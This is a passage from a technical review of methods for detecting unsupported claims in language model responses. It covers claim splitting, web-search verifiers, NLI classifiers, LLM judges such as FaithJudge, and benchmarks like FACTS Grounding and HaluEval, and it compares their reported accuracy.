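The best automated version for each system came within two points of the human score. Wrong passes and wrong failures cancel out in an average, so this does not mean that 98% of the verdicts were right. ChatGPT was the better judge of individual claims, but most of its mistakes were wrong passes. A smaller model, combined with a second method, made mistakes in both directions, which brought it closer to the human score for two of the three systems.

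### Errors in splitting

Errors in the first two steps can make the verdict wrong before any search begins. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, argue that extracted claims should follow from the response, cover everything in it that can be checked, and keep enough context. Lost context can be hard to notice. Their example is a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles in which John Smith supported government regulations. The extracted claim "John Smith supports government regulations" makes sense on its own but leaves out electric vehicles. A search might find him opposing regulation of AI or healthcare, and the claim would fail the check even though the original sentence was accurate.

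Lost context can also produce the right verdict for the wrong reason. If "Miller has been described as the architect of Trump's controversial immigration policies" becomes "Miller has been described as an architect", a page about a building designer called Miller will support it. Metropolitansky and Larson therefore propose searching for evidence and checking the claim twice, once as extracted and once with as much context as possible. They treat the missing context as harmful if the verdict changes.

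It is also unclear how finely to split a sentence into claims. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" contains two claims, but one could also extract "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists". The Claimify system discards ambiguous sentences whose meaning remains unclear in context. This avoids checking the wrong claim but leaves those sentences unchecked.

Manual reviews suggest that outright misstatements are rare. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two reviewers read 410 extracted claims and found one that misstated the response and 13 that made no sense on their own. *VetScore* (2026), which checks answers to veterinary questions, reports problems in 11 of 120 passages. Most were minor, and correcting them barely changed the scores. However, *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim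 Verification* (2026) describes a recurring error that occurs when a claim with several parts is not split. The verifier may then accept the whole claim based on evidence for only one part.

Even when splitting is accurate, its benefit depends heavily on the search that follows. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, split 399 complex rumours from Twitter into 1,169 smaller claims, and annotators marked the news sentences relevant to each one. Splitting made verdicts on the rumours significantly more accurate when each small claim came with its own evidence. When every small claim came with the same evidence for the whole rumour, splitting didn't improve the verdicts and often made them worse. They also found that wrong verdicts on the small claims did more damage than abstentions.

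### Searching the web

Wikipedia lacks the evidence for many claims, so later systems search the web. The best known is SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, which appeared in 2024. *HalluLens* (2025) describes it as a combination of GPT-3.5-turbo and Google Search. According to *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a language model first extracts self-contained claims from the response. For each claim, it writes a search query, reads the results, and writes another query based on them. After five rounds, it reasons about whether the results support the claim. SAFE's companion score also measures recall relative to the response length people prefer, so a model cannot score well just by making few claims, as it can with FActScore.

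SAFE checks claims against only the short extracts on a page of search results. This works for facts that an encyclopedia states in one sentence. Fan and colleagues point out that SAFE can reject a true claim whose evidence is in a table or footnote, and accept a false one because an extract is ambiguous.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *JointCQ*, focused on the steps before the verdict by training a 14-billion-parameter model to write the claims and a search query for each in a single pass. Google returns ten extracts per query, and a second model labels each claim correct, hallucinated or unverifiable. To make the training data, they had a larger model generate claims and queries and kept only those that passed a set of tests. Over 90% of the outputs passed most of the tests, but only 61.8% of the claims passed the test for making sense on their own.

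On 1,000 answers in English and Chinese, JointCQ classified 74.2% correctly, compared with 71.4% for FacTool, an earlier search-based detector, and 66.6% for GPT-4.1. When Xu and colleagues searched with the claims themselves instead of separate queries, the F1 score for individual sentences fell by 4.8 points. *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged items that are hallucinations, and recall, the share of hallucinations that the detector flags.

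Xu and colleagues also labelled 100 claims by hand, using the same search results as the verifier. For the 93 claims that could be judged from those results, the verifier's labels matched theirs 91.4% of the time. They conclude that the main weakness lies in the steps before verification, as it did in FEVER seven years earlier.

JointCQ scores unverifiable claims as free of hallucination. Faithfulness checks do the opposite and fail neutral claims, but JointCQ's rule is reasonable for web searches. If ten search extracts do not mention a museum's café, that is only weak evidence that the museum does not have one.

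### Searching inside a long source

Retrieval is also useful when a source is given but is too long for the detector. *Grounded in Context* (Gerner, Madvil and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for NLI models that can read only 512 tokens at once. The authors work for Deepchecks, which sells tools for evaluating language model applications.

Their program cuts the response into pieces of at most 60 tokens and removes those that make no factual claim, such as greetings and titles. It also cuts the source into chunks. For each claim, it retrieves the most relevant chunks, as many as fit alongside the claim in 512 tokens, and an NLI model scores the claim against them. The program then combines the scores, giving extra weight to low ones. Whereas SummaC ran the NLI model on every pair of sentences, this program first selects chunks with a search that needs less compute than the NLI model.

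Gerner and colleagues report an F1 of 0.83 on RAGTruth, a benchmark of answers, news summaries and texts written from structured data. The company's current version achieved that score with a proprietary NLI model and further improvements that the paper does not describe in detail. The published method, which uses models from other groups, scored 0.72.

The 0.83 is also hard to compare with the other detectors' scores in the paper, because its precision and recall are simple averages over the three tasks, while the others appear to pool all the responses. Pooling gives more weight to the texts written from structured data, where hallucinations are most common and where the system did worst, with an F1 of 0.72. Its F1 for question answering was 0.90, which is surprisingly high given that the best detector trained on RAGTruth scored 0.75.

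Gerner and colleagues acknowledge that the small window leaves room for few chunks, so the right one is more likely to be missing. They expected newer NLI models that read 8,192 tokens to ease the problem.

### Missed, scattered and conflicting evidence

When the search misses a passage that supports a claim, the claim looks just like a hallucination. *Logic Matters in Lightweight Hallucination Classification for RAG System* (Yang and Huang, 2026) illustrates this with the premise "I am a dog". An NLI model gave an entailment score of 0.023 to "I am a cat", which contradicts the premise, and 0.022 to "You are a cat", which is unrelated to it. A low score could therefore mean that the evidence conflicts with the claim or that the search returned the wrong evidence.

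People miss passages too. FEVER's annotators found 72.4% of the evidence found by experts who had no time limit. One claim in *FActScore* was that Zamfir Arbore had worked for the newspaper *Românul*. Annotators marked it as unsupported, although Wikipedia supports it on the newspaper's page, but not on Arbore's.

At other times, a claim's absence from a source is evidence against it. PerplexityAI listed *Cleopatra* (1934) among Julia Faye's films, but her Wikipedia page doesn't mention the film and the film's page doesn't mention her. Min and colleagues call this a page-level contradiction, because Wikipedia would probably have mentioned the role if she had played it. No NLI model could reach that conclusion from a few retrieved passages, because it depends on reading both pages in full and expecting them to be fairly complete.

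Support may also be spread over several passages. In FEVER, 16.8% of claims need more than one sentence of evidence, and 12.2% need more than one page. One claim is that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA. One page places the riots in Los Angeles County, and another describes that county as the most populous. The second page might not mention the riots, so a search based on the claim's words could easily miss it.

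Even when a detector has found both passages that support a claim, it can miss the entailment if it tests them separately, as with SummaC's sentence pairs. Yang and Huang tested the hypothesis that the capital of CountryA is CityA. The entailment score was 0.030 with "CityA is a capital city" as the premise, 0.117 with "CityA is a city of CountryA", and 0.632 with both sentences together.

One remedy is to group passages before running the NLI model. The program cuts the retrieved documents into chunks and links those that are close in meaning. It then merges chunks into groups, starting with the links that connect otherwise separate clusters. An NLI model scores the response against each group, and the final score weights each group by its relevance. In one example, the question is what football position the manager of Tianjin Quanjian once held, and the expected answer is "Captain". No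 single passage identifies Fabio Cannavaro as both the manager and a former captain, and the best score from any one passage was 0.115, below the cut-off of 0.4. Merging the two relevant passages raised the score to 0.842.

Yang and Huang tested this on questions that each require two documents. They paired each question at random with a faithful or a hallucinated answer, so guessing would score 50%. In the hardest set, the hallucinated answers combine individually correct facts in the wrong way. The table gives accuracy on that set for four NLI models, including HHEM, which is very small.

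| NLI model | Parameters | Without grouping | With grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 0.06 billion | 52.5% | 82.4% |
| AlignScore (large) | 0.4 billion | 49.9% | 70.6% |
| MiniCheck | about 1 billion | 78.3% | 85.0% |
| TrueTeacher | 11 billion | 81.1% | 80.2% |

Without grouping, the two smallest models performed close to chance. Grouping improved them greatly but did not help the largest model, so it seems to make up for a limitation of small models. Because grouping relies on similarity of meaning rather than logic, it can bring the right passages together but leaves the inference to the NLI model. The system's F1 was only 41.0 out of 100 on RAGTruth's texts from structured data, where similarity is a poor guide.

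Finally, retrieved passages may conflict. Thorne and colleagues found that one Wikipedia page ranked Pakistan's GDP 41st in the world and another 42nd. A detector that accepts any claim supported by at least one passage will accept both rankings. If it uses only the top result, its verdict depends on the order of the search results. FActScore assumes that its source does not contradict itself, and Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia partly because this roughly holds there. The assumption is much less safe on the web, which contains both old and new pages. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* notes that evidence from the wrong date can significantly affect results for time-sensitive claims. For example, a page from 2019 may support the claim that the museum is closed on Mondays even after the museum has changed its hours.

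### Checking a response against the sources it cites

If a response cites its own sources, the detector can check those first. *HalluHard* is a benchmark of 950 opening questions about law, research, medicine and programming, each with follow-up questions. The prompts require models to cite a source for their factual claims. Outside programming, the judge checks whether the cited work exists and the reference is correct, and whether the work supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. In one example, a model cited SimpleQA, a set of test questions, and described it as covering "time-sensitive knowledge". The reference is correct, but the claim fails the second check because SimpleQA's questions must have answers that do not change over time.

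To reach these verdicts, a language model plans up to five rounds of searching and stops when it has enough evidence. In each round, the program can download about two web pages and one PDF in full. It splits them into blocks and keeps the most relevant, up to about 1,500 words. A judging model then rules on the claim, and if it cannot decide, a model that can search the web takes over. Unlike SAFE, this method can give the judge evidence from deep inside a paper, but only if the right blocks are selected.

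Fan and colleagues compared the judge with two postgraduate students who labelled more than 120 claims from ten responses. The judge agreed with the students' consensus on whether the cited work supports the claim 87.9% of the time, and SAFE did so 81.8% of the time. The students agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. The two systems were closer on references, at 97.0% and 94.0%, presumably because a search extract is often enough to show that a paper exists. Differences of a few points mean little because the claims came from so few responses.

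Claude Opus 4.5 had an average hallucination rate of 60.0% without web search and 30.2% with it. These rates are high, but Fan and colleagues chose difficult questions, and stronger models have appeared since. The more lasting result is the gap between how often references were incorrect and how often the cited work did not support the claim. On research questions, web search reduced GPT-5.2's incorrect references from 28.1% to 6.4% of claims, but the cited work still did not support 51.6% of claims, down from 73.8%. Fan and colleagues attribute this partly to the models being unable to open the PDFs that their searches found. A detector that checked only whether the citations were real would have passed most of those unsupported claims.

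## What part does the user's prompt play?

An NLI model compares the source with the response, but whether the response is faithful can also depend on the prompt. Suppose a visitor asks about the museum, "Can I visit on Monday?", and the model responds, "No." The museum is closed on Mondays according to the source, so the response is faithful. But an NLI model can't determine this from the source and the word "No" alone, because "No" asserts nothing without the question. If the visitor had asked, "Is it closed on Monday?", the same response would contradict the source.

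Some detectors don't receive the prompt. The sample request in Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG*, the documentation for a commercial detector, contains an answer and a list of facts but not the user's question. This works for an answer like "The museum is closed on Mondays", which can be understood on its own, but not for "No", which can't be checked without knowing the question.

A program can take the prompt into account in three ways. It can rewrite the question and answer as a single statement, add the prompt to the premise, or give the source, prompt and response to an *LLM judge*, a general language model instructed to act as a detector.

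### Rewriting the question and answer

Chen, Choi and Durrett (2021), in *Can NLI Models Verify QA Systems' Predictions?*, used the first approach to check short answers that a question-answering model had picked out of a passage. One model turns the question and answer into a statement. A second model rewrites the passage's key sentence so that it makes sense on its own, and an NLI model then tests whether that sentence entails the statement. For example, "Who plays the bad guy in The Good Place?" and "Ted Danson" become "Ted Danson plays the bad guy in The Good Place". The passage names Danson as the actor who plays Michael but doesn't mention that Michael is the villain, so the NLI model rejects the answer even though it is true.

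They tried this with an NLI model trained on MultiNLI, using questions that included some the passages could not answer. The NLI model accepted 82.5% of the correct answers to answerable questions and rejected 78.5% of the question-answering model's answers to unanswerable ones. Results were worse when the hypothesis was just the question followed by the answer.

The rewriting was fairly reliable. Chen and colleagues read 300 errors made by a later version of their checker and traced only 18 to either rewriting step. In another 67, the checker had rejected a right answer because the passage did not support it, which is the correct verdict for a test of faithfulness.

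However, rewriting can hide a bad answer. When the question was "How old is the vice president of the United States?" and the answer was "Mike Pence", the program produced "Mike Pence is the vice president of the United States". A source could easily support that statement, even though it doesn't answer the question.

### False assumptions in the prompt

Adding the prompt to the premise avoids rewriting, but it treats the user's words as evidence. Suppose the visitor asks, "Is the museum's café open on Mondays?", and the model responds, "No, the café is closed on Mondays." The source doesn't mention a café. If the question is part of the premise, an NLI model may assume the café exists and infer from the museum's closure that it is closed. The response then passes, and the visitor still believes there is a café.

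If the hypothesis includes the question, the source must also support the question's assumptions. For example, Chen and colleagues used the question "What naval base fell to the Normans?" with a passage in which the base, Dyrrachium, falls to the Byzantines. The question-answering model answered "Dyrrachium" anyway. When the question and answer were combined into a statement that Dyrrachium fell to the Normans, the NLI model rejected it.

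A prompt sometimes contains facts that a response may use. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google benchmark that tests long responses based on documents. In one of its prompts, a user mentions a sister in New York before asking how window-washing robots work. A response can reasonably rely on the prompt when it refers to the sister's city. The benchmark's definition allows this, since it counts a claim as grounded if the user's request or the document supports it. The judge's instructions are narrower. They present the question and the document separately and call for a check against the document. A sensible compromise would be to accept users' statements about themselves as support for a claim, but not their statements about the subject of the source.

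Models often accept false assumptions in a user's question. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) found that reasoning models failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false assumptions in questions about health, science and general knowledge. Their accuracy was only 2% to 11% higher than that of models without reasoning. These errors concerned the world rather than a supplied document, but a detector for document-based answers has to account for the same behaviour.

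A separate judge can test whether a response challenges a false assumption in the prompt. In *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026), the judge receives the question, the false assumption, the correct information and the response. This is much easier than a detector's usual task, because someone has already found the assumption and corrected it. The system in *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) has to find false assumptions itself. It breaks a question into its assumptions, adds the assumption that there is one clear answer, and asks a model with retrieved evidence whether any of them are false. The paper's main finding is that weak checking makes question answering worse in general, presumably because the system starts correcting users who were right.

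### Query-conditioned NLI

The third approach keeps the three texts separate. *Benchmarking Query-Conditioned Natural Language Inference* (Canby, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines a version of NLI that takes a premise document, a hypothesis document and a question, called the query. The label describes how the two documents relate on the point the question raises. In ordinary NLI, "Jack is working in the park" contradicts "Jack is sleeping in the park". With the question "Where is Jack?", the label becomes entailment, because Jack is in the park in both sentences.

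They used GPT-4o to convert four existing datasets to this format, giving 21,655 test examples:

- **SNLI:** The model wrote two paragraphs and a question for each pair of captions, so that each caption answers the question from one of the paragraphs.
- **RobustQA:** Pairs of passages answer the same yes-or-no question, and the task is to find the pairs that disagree.
- **RAGTruth:** The premise is a set of retrieved passages, the hypothesis is a model's response to them, and the question is the one the model was answering.
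- **FActScore:** The premise is a Wikipedia biography and the hypothesis is a model's biography of the same person. Each claim that annotators had checked becomes a question, so a pair of biographies has 28 questions on average. For the actor Lanny Flaherty, the two texts agree on his profession but not on his date of birth.

Five models from the GPT and Gemini families then acted as judges, with and without the question. The table shows their average balanced accuracy when their instructions included a few worked examples. It also shows how many labels were right in a manual check of 33 to 51 examples per dataset.

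| Dataset | Test examples | Labels correct | With the question | Without the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 4,452 | 75.8% | 69.2% | 54.6% |
| RobustQA | 2,578 | 93.9% | 64.8% | 57.8% |
| RAGTruth | 829 | 81.8% | 72.6% | 67.8% |
| FActScore | 13,796 | 84.3% | 79.8% | 59.5% |

The judges did worse without the question on all four datasets, but the largest drop, on the FActScore set, is partly due to how the data is labeled. The same two biographies have different labels for different questions, so no judge could get them all right without seeing the question. Even choosing the most common label for each pair would score only 75%.

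On RAGTruth, the dataset closest to ordinary hallucination detection, the drop was less than 5 points. Canby and colleagues explain that the response already addresses the question, so seeing the question adds less. This result is probably a fair guide for long responses, but it provides little evidence about short answers like "No". It also rests on only 134 unfaithful examples and on models that are now old.

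Canby and colleagues also tried answering the question from each document separately and then comparing only the two answers. This can fail when the answers describe the same thing differently. If one document yields "the only girl in the class" and the other "Charlotte", a model given only these answers cannot determine that they refer to the same person. On RAGTruth, where many questions are open-ended, the method scored 58.8%.

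Query-conditioned NLI is also more lenient than a test of faithfulness. Suppose the response to "Can I visit on Monday?" is "No, it is closed on Mondays, but it has a café," and the source confirms the closure but doesn't mention a café. The label is entailment because the café has no bearing on the question, even though the response is unfaithful. Users can therefore use the label to judge the answer to their question, but not the rest of the response.

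### What the prompt permits

Prompts also differ in how much a response may add to the source. Every example in FACTS Grounding instructs the model to rely only on the document, even when outside knowledge conflicts with it. Jacovi and colleagues excluded requests that call for creative writing, mathematics or expert knowledge, so this instruction rarely prevents the model from giving users what they want.

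Checking every claim against the source is a poor fit for a prompt such as "Explain this to me." Suppose a patient gives a model a blood-test result that lists a figure for HbA1c. A helpful response would explain that HbA1c reflects average blood sugar over the past two or three months. If the test result doesn't include that explanation, the detector will flag it, even though the patient needed it. One solution is to add a medical reference work to the source, which gives the detector more text to search for evidence. Another is to check only the claims about the patient's own results, but then a wrong explanation would pass.

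### Opinions, greetings and refusals

Some sentences make no claim that a source could support. No description of the museum entails or contradicts "Enjoy your visit!", so a detector that treats neutral sentences as unsupported will flag it. Personal remarks similarly lowered scores on the dialogue data in *TRUE*. FACTS Grounding avoids this problem by not requiring support for such sentences. The instructions for two of its three original judges include a separate label for opinions, greetings, questions and disclaimers.

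*With a Little Push, NLI Models can Robustly and Efficiently Predict Faithfulness* (2023) adapts the NLI model instead. It adds training examples suited to dialogue, uses the probability of contradiction as well as the probability of entailment, and runs the model several times with parts of it randomly switched off. Together, these changes significantly outperformed earlier methods on *TRUE*'s datasets. The contradiction score should help to separate a greeting from a claim that the source contradicts, but it can't separate a greeting from an invented café, because the source contradicts neither.

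Refusals are harder because some of them make claims. "I can't help with that" makes no claim about the museum, but "The document does not give the ticket price" makes one about the whole source. That claim is true of the two-sentence source, but neither sentence entails it, so a detector that looks for a supporting passage may flag an honest refusal. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that compares 16 detectors, labels refusals as "abstention" and leaves them out of the scores. This is fair to the detectors, but the benchmark therefore does not measure how often they flag refusals by mistake.

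### Supported responses that fail the user

The entailment test checks only whether the source supports the claims in a response, not whether they answer the user's prompt. "It opened in 1931" can be fully supported but useless to someone who asked about Monday's opening hours. Deleting claims from a faithful response never makes it unfaithful, and even a blank response is faithful because it has no unsupported claims.

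A supported response can also mislead by omission. Suppose the museum's source also contains the sentences "Entry is free on Sundays. Visitors must book Sunday tickets a week ahead." On Saturday, a visitor asks how to get in free the next day, and the model responds, "Entry is free on Sundays." The source entails this response, but the response omits the booking requirement, which the visitor can no longer meet.

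Jacovi and colleagues designed FACTS Grounding so that models could not score well by being evasive. In one of their examples, a user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, and the response is that the company "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue". The benchmark has 1,719 requests, about half of them private, with documents of up to 32,000 tokens. Each response goes through two tests:

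1. **Does it address the request?** An LLM judge lists the request's stated and implied instructions, ranks them by importance and checks the response against each one. It also sees another response for comparison. If all three judges find major issues, the response is ineligible and counts as inaccurate.
2. **Is it grounded?** The same three models check whether every claim that needs support has it.

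The final score is the share of responses that pass both tests, averaged over the judges.

The first test is lenient because Jacovi and colleagues wanted to remove only the worst responses and keep the focus on grounding, so they disqualified a response only if all three judges agreed. On the most natural reading of their results from 450 responses with known labels, each judge missed between 63% and 81% of the ineligible responses, so a unanimous vote could catch at most about a fifth of them. Disqualifying responses lowered the models' average scores by only 0.4 to 2.9 points.

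The judges receive the user's request but not the document, because this setup gave a higher macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for eligible and ineligible responses. A judge can still detect a vague answer, but it has no access to the rule on booking Sunday tickets unless the comparison response mentions it.

The current version, FACTS Grounding v2, dates from December 2025. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) kept the same requests but changed the judges to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 and slightly revised their instructions. It now describes the grounding test first, though the order doesn't affect the score because a response must pass both tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 74.2%, ahead of the newer Gemini 3 Pro with 69.0%. The best score in the original version was 83.6%, but the two versions' scores are not comparable because the judges changed. By late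 March 2026, GPT-5.2 led with 76.17%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026).

Another benchmark in the same suite, which consists of questions about images, measures omission more directly. For each question, annotators list the essential facts that a good answer should contain. A judge then separately assesses whether the response covers those facts and whether it contains any contradictions. GPT-5 avoided contradictions more often than Gemini 3 Pro (64.7% to 57.3%) but covered the essential facts less often (59.9% to 68.4%). Cheng and colleagues set the cut-off for coverage at half of the essential facts, so a response could pass without the one that mattered most to the user. The method also needs a person to list the facts for every question, which is practical for a benchmark but not for a detector that checks responses as users receive them.

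## How do current detectors decide, and how accurate are they?

To check each response before a visitor sees it, the museum could use a detector that runs the source and the response through a small network once, or one that asks a large language model several questions about each sentence. One check can cost more than a hundred times as much as another, and the more expensive checks are not always more accurate.

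### What happens to one response

The design that takes the least compute is a small classifier that does only this task. HHEM, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model, takes the source and the response and returns one score for how well the source supports the response. For the earlier museum response, with its wrong Monday opening and unsupported café, the score should be low, but it would not show which claims lowered it. HHEM comes from Vectara, a company that sells tools for *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which a model answers from passages that a search step has fetched. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the open version has 110 million parameters. Most of its training data is confidential, but the data includes examples from RAGTruth. MiniCheck works the same way, and its largest version has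 7 billion parameters.

A score still needs a cut-off, and a bad one can make a good classifier perform badly. Lei and colleagues ran AlignScore on a set of CNN and *Daily Mail* summaries and measured its macro-F1 over faithful and unfaithful responses. It was 54.9 out of 100 with a cut-off of 0.5, and 82.9 with a cut-off chosen to suit their six test sets as a whole.

An LLM judge needs no training of its own. It receives the source, the response and instructions, and writes a verdict. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) gives a short example of the instructions, used with GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They define hallucination as information that the article does not support. The judge must give a reason and quote the exact words at fault, as few as possible, or answer "none". It has to quote only the first problem it finds, so for the museum it might return "open on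 Mondays" and not mention the café. This takes only one call, but a large model has to read the whole source and write an answer.

FaithJudge, which Tamber and colleagues introduced, gives the judge worked examples along with the source and the new response. These examples are other models' responses to the same source, on which people have marked the unsupported passages. The judge again returns a verdict, but the input is much longer, and someone must first pay annotators to mark the examples.

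CoNLI, the chain of NLI questions that Lei and colleagues designed, makes several calls per response:

1. A program splits the response into sentences.
2. For each sentence, a language model finds the relevant passages in the source, reasons about them and chooses entailment, contradiction or neutral. A sentence that gets either of the last two labels fails and goes no further.
3. In each sentence that passed, another program marks the entities, such as names, dates and quantities.
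4. The language model gets a new question about each entity and ignores the rest of the sentence. One unsupported entity is enough to fail the sentence.

After a sentence such as "It opened in 1931" passes the sentence check, Lei and colleagues' method asks a separate question about "1931". They added these entity questions because they noticed that language models can overlook details in a sentence that sounds right overall. With GPT-4 as the judge, the questions raised macro-F1 from 85.8 to 87.6 on the 503 summary sentences that Kryściński and colleagues had labelled. On another set of summaries, the F1 for hallucinated ones rose from 57.8 to 62.8, but the F1 for faithful ones fell from 75.3 to 72.5. The extra questions can only add failures, and some of the sentences they fail will be faithful. An optional second stage uses the reasons from the failed checks to rewrite the response.

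FaithLens, from December 2025, is a trained model with 8 billion parameters. It takes a source and one claim, then writes out its reasoning, an explanation for the user, and the verdict, in that order. This makes it slower than a classifier of the same size that returns only a label.

*FaithLens* had no human-written explanations to train on, so it used a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to write them for public examples that already had labels. It discarded an example if DeepSeek's verdict was wrong, if the explanation did not raise the probability that the model in training gave to the correct label, or if the example did not help with a varied set of other cases. This cut the training data from 52,000 examples to 28,000. A final round of reinforcement learning rewarded correct verdicts and explanations that led a weaker model to the right verdict when it read them alongside the source and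 the claim. That seems a loose test of an explanation, because one that simply stated the right verdict would probably pass.

The reward for explanations improved them. GPT-4.1 rated the finished model's explanations at 90.4 out of 100, compared with 84.7 for a version trained without the reward. However, GPT-4.1 rated only explanations of correct verdicts, and a fluent explanation of a wrong verdict could persuade the user to accept it.

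### A comparison on four datasets

Tamber and colleagues tested classifiers and judges on four sets of human-labeled summaries. Nine of the ten authors did this work at Vectara. The results are unfavorable to Vectara's own HHEM, but the company also has an interest in FaithJudge.

The table gives balanced accuracy averaged over the four datasets. The test had two versions, one in which the detector judged the whole summary at once and one in which it checked each claim after a language model had split the summary into claims. For the general models, the whole-summary figure comes from the better of two sets of instructions.

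| Detector | Parameters | Whole summary | Claim by claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Undisclosed | 77.4% | 73.0% |
| o3-mini (high reasoning setting) | Undisclosed | 76.2% | 72.1% |
| Qwen-2.5 | 72 billion | 75.3% | 70.8% |
| Llama-3.3 | 70 billion | 74.4% | 72.3% |
| MiniCheck (largest) | 7 billion | 73.5% | 71.2% |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 0.11 billion | 65.8% | 67.1% |
| MiniCheck (small) | 0.36 billion | 62.5% | 68.8% |
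| TrueTeacher | 11 billion | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| AlignScore (large) | 0.36 billion | 58.3% | 65.2% |

Splitting helped the three smallest detectors in the table and hurt the larger ones. This fits the earlier evidence that small NLI models do better with short pieces of text. The comparison is less controlled for the general models because the instructions for checking lists of claims differed from those for whole summaries. *FaithLens* reports a later test in which splitting with GPT-4.1 changed every detector's macro-F1 by less than a point in either direction.

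The wording of the instructions mattered about as much as the choice of model. Qwen-2.5 scored 67.4% with one set of instructions for judging whole summaries and 75.3% with the other. A single score for "GPT-4o as a judge" therefore describes that model with one particular set of instructions.

The average also depends on the datasets. GPT-4o scored between 80.4% and 85.1% on three of them and 62.5% on the fourth, FaithBench. FaithBench contains 75 articles chosen because existing detectors disagreed about their summaries. GPT-4o was one of those detectors, so this selection put it at a disadvantage. On the other three datasets, GPT-4o averages 82.4% and the largest MiniCheck averages 79.4%.

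### Why FaithJudge does better

Each FaithBench article has summaries by ten language models. To test FaithJudge, Tamber and colleagues showed a judge model nine of the summaries with the annotators' marks and asked whether the tenth was faithful. With o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy was 84.0%. The best earlier result on the dataset was 68.8%, from the same model given only instructions. FaithJudge flagged 322 of the 396 clearly unfaithful summaries and judged 176 of the 203 faithful ones to be faithful.

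These figures leave out borderline summaries. A second test counted those as unfaithful and added responses from RAGTruth, again with o3-mini as the judge:

| Task | Instructions only | With annotated examples |
|---|---|---|
| FaithBench, summaries | 65.2% | 77.6% |
| RAGTruth, summaries | 80.3% | 84.9% |
| RAGTruth, answers to questions | 81.6% | 85.4% |
| RAGTruth, texts from structured data | 75.1% | 85.1% |

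The gain is large, but it depends on annotated responses to the same source. Language models that summarise the same article probably get some of the same details wrong. Once annotators have marked those errors in nine summaries, the judge can look for them in the tenth. The judge also caught more of the unfaithful summaries when it was given more examples. When the museum adds a new page, nobody has annotated any responses to it, so FaithJudge has no examples of that page to give its judge. Examples from other pages might help a little, but these tests only used examples from the same source as the summary being judged.

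The method does suit a leaderboard, which can use the same sources for every model. Vectara has run one since 2023, using HHEM to estimate how many of each model's summaries of a fixed set of short passages are unfaithful. By 2025 it had covered more than 130 models. Tamber and colleagues compared its ranking of the ten FaithBench models with the human annotators' ranking. The leaderboard put 16 of the 45 pairs in the wrong order, compared with 6 for FaithJudge. Part of that gap may arise because FaithJudge ranked the models on the same articles as the annotators, while the leaderboard used a wider set. Even so, small differences on the HHEM leaderboard are weak evidence of which model is more faithful.

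### Natural and planted errors

The errors in these four datasets are natural, meaning that models made them while trying to write a faithful summary. Other benchmarks contain deliberate errors. The best known is HaluEval, which has 10,000 examples each for question answering, dialogue and summarisation. ChatGPT wrote its wrong responses and was instructed to make them plausible.

In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain the appeal of planting errors in text. Natural errors are fairly rare, turn up unpredictably, vary from model to model and are expensive to label. Someone who plants an error already knows where it is and what the correct text was. Qiu and colleagues planted errors at three levels of subtlety and kept only those that several models rated as well made.

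However, a model that plants errors can leave traces unrelated to whether the source supports the response. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, from June 2026, tests detectors on HaluEval that can run on an ordinary laptop. One of them, ROUGE-L, measures how much of its wording a response shares with the source. In HaluEval, hallucinated answers usually share more than faithful ones, because ChatGPT wrote them to sound relevant. Treating overlap as a sign of hallucination gave an ROC AUC of 81.7 on question answering, which beat the 79.5 of an NLI model with 184 million parameters. The same rule would make no sense for natural responses, because it would rate an answer copied word for word from the source as the most likely hallucination.

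The best detector in that benchmark combined the NLI score with a measure of similarity in meaning, again treating higher similarity as a sign of an unfaithful response. It scored 87.3 on question answering and 74.9 on dialogue. Some of that success probably comes from patterns in ChatGPT's writing rather than from an ability to tell whether the source supports the response.

On HaluEval's summaries, the combined detector scored only 57.4 and the NLI model alone 56.7, both close to guessing. Most of the problem was the set-up. The NLI model read only the first 800 characters of each document, and the median document had 3,458. Doubling the limit to 1,600 characters raised the model's score to 62.9, but doubling it again to 3,200 lowered the score to 57.7 because many inputs were then longer than the model was built to handle. Splitting the document into chunks and the summary into sentences,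 as SummaC does, gave 68.3 with the same model. This took about twenty times as many NLI calls, and the laptop used for the test could run about four a second.

Planted errors are not always easier to catch than natural ones. When Lei and colleagues tested CoNLI with GPT-4 on HaluEval, which contains planted errors, its macro-F1 was 84.9 on answers but 67.7 on summaries. On four sets of summaries with natural errors, it scored between 78.4 and 87.6. Those natural errors came from much weaker summarisation systems than today's, which may have made them easier to spot. A detector's score on planted errors is therefore a poor guide to how it would do on natural ones, and could be too high or too low.

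Qiu and colleagues also planted errors in the records of *agents*, models that carry out a task in many steps with tools such as search. In one type of error, the agent calls the right tool but misreports the result, so the tool's output serves as the source. Fourteen language models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether each record contained an error, and they could answer "uncertain" for half credit. Guessing would score 50%. The best accuracy was 72.4% in English and 64.6% in Chinese. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached about 84% on the benchmark's encyclopedia-style texts, but that part tests world knowledge without supplying a source.

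### Detectors that do not compare the response with the source

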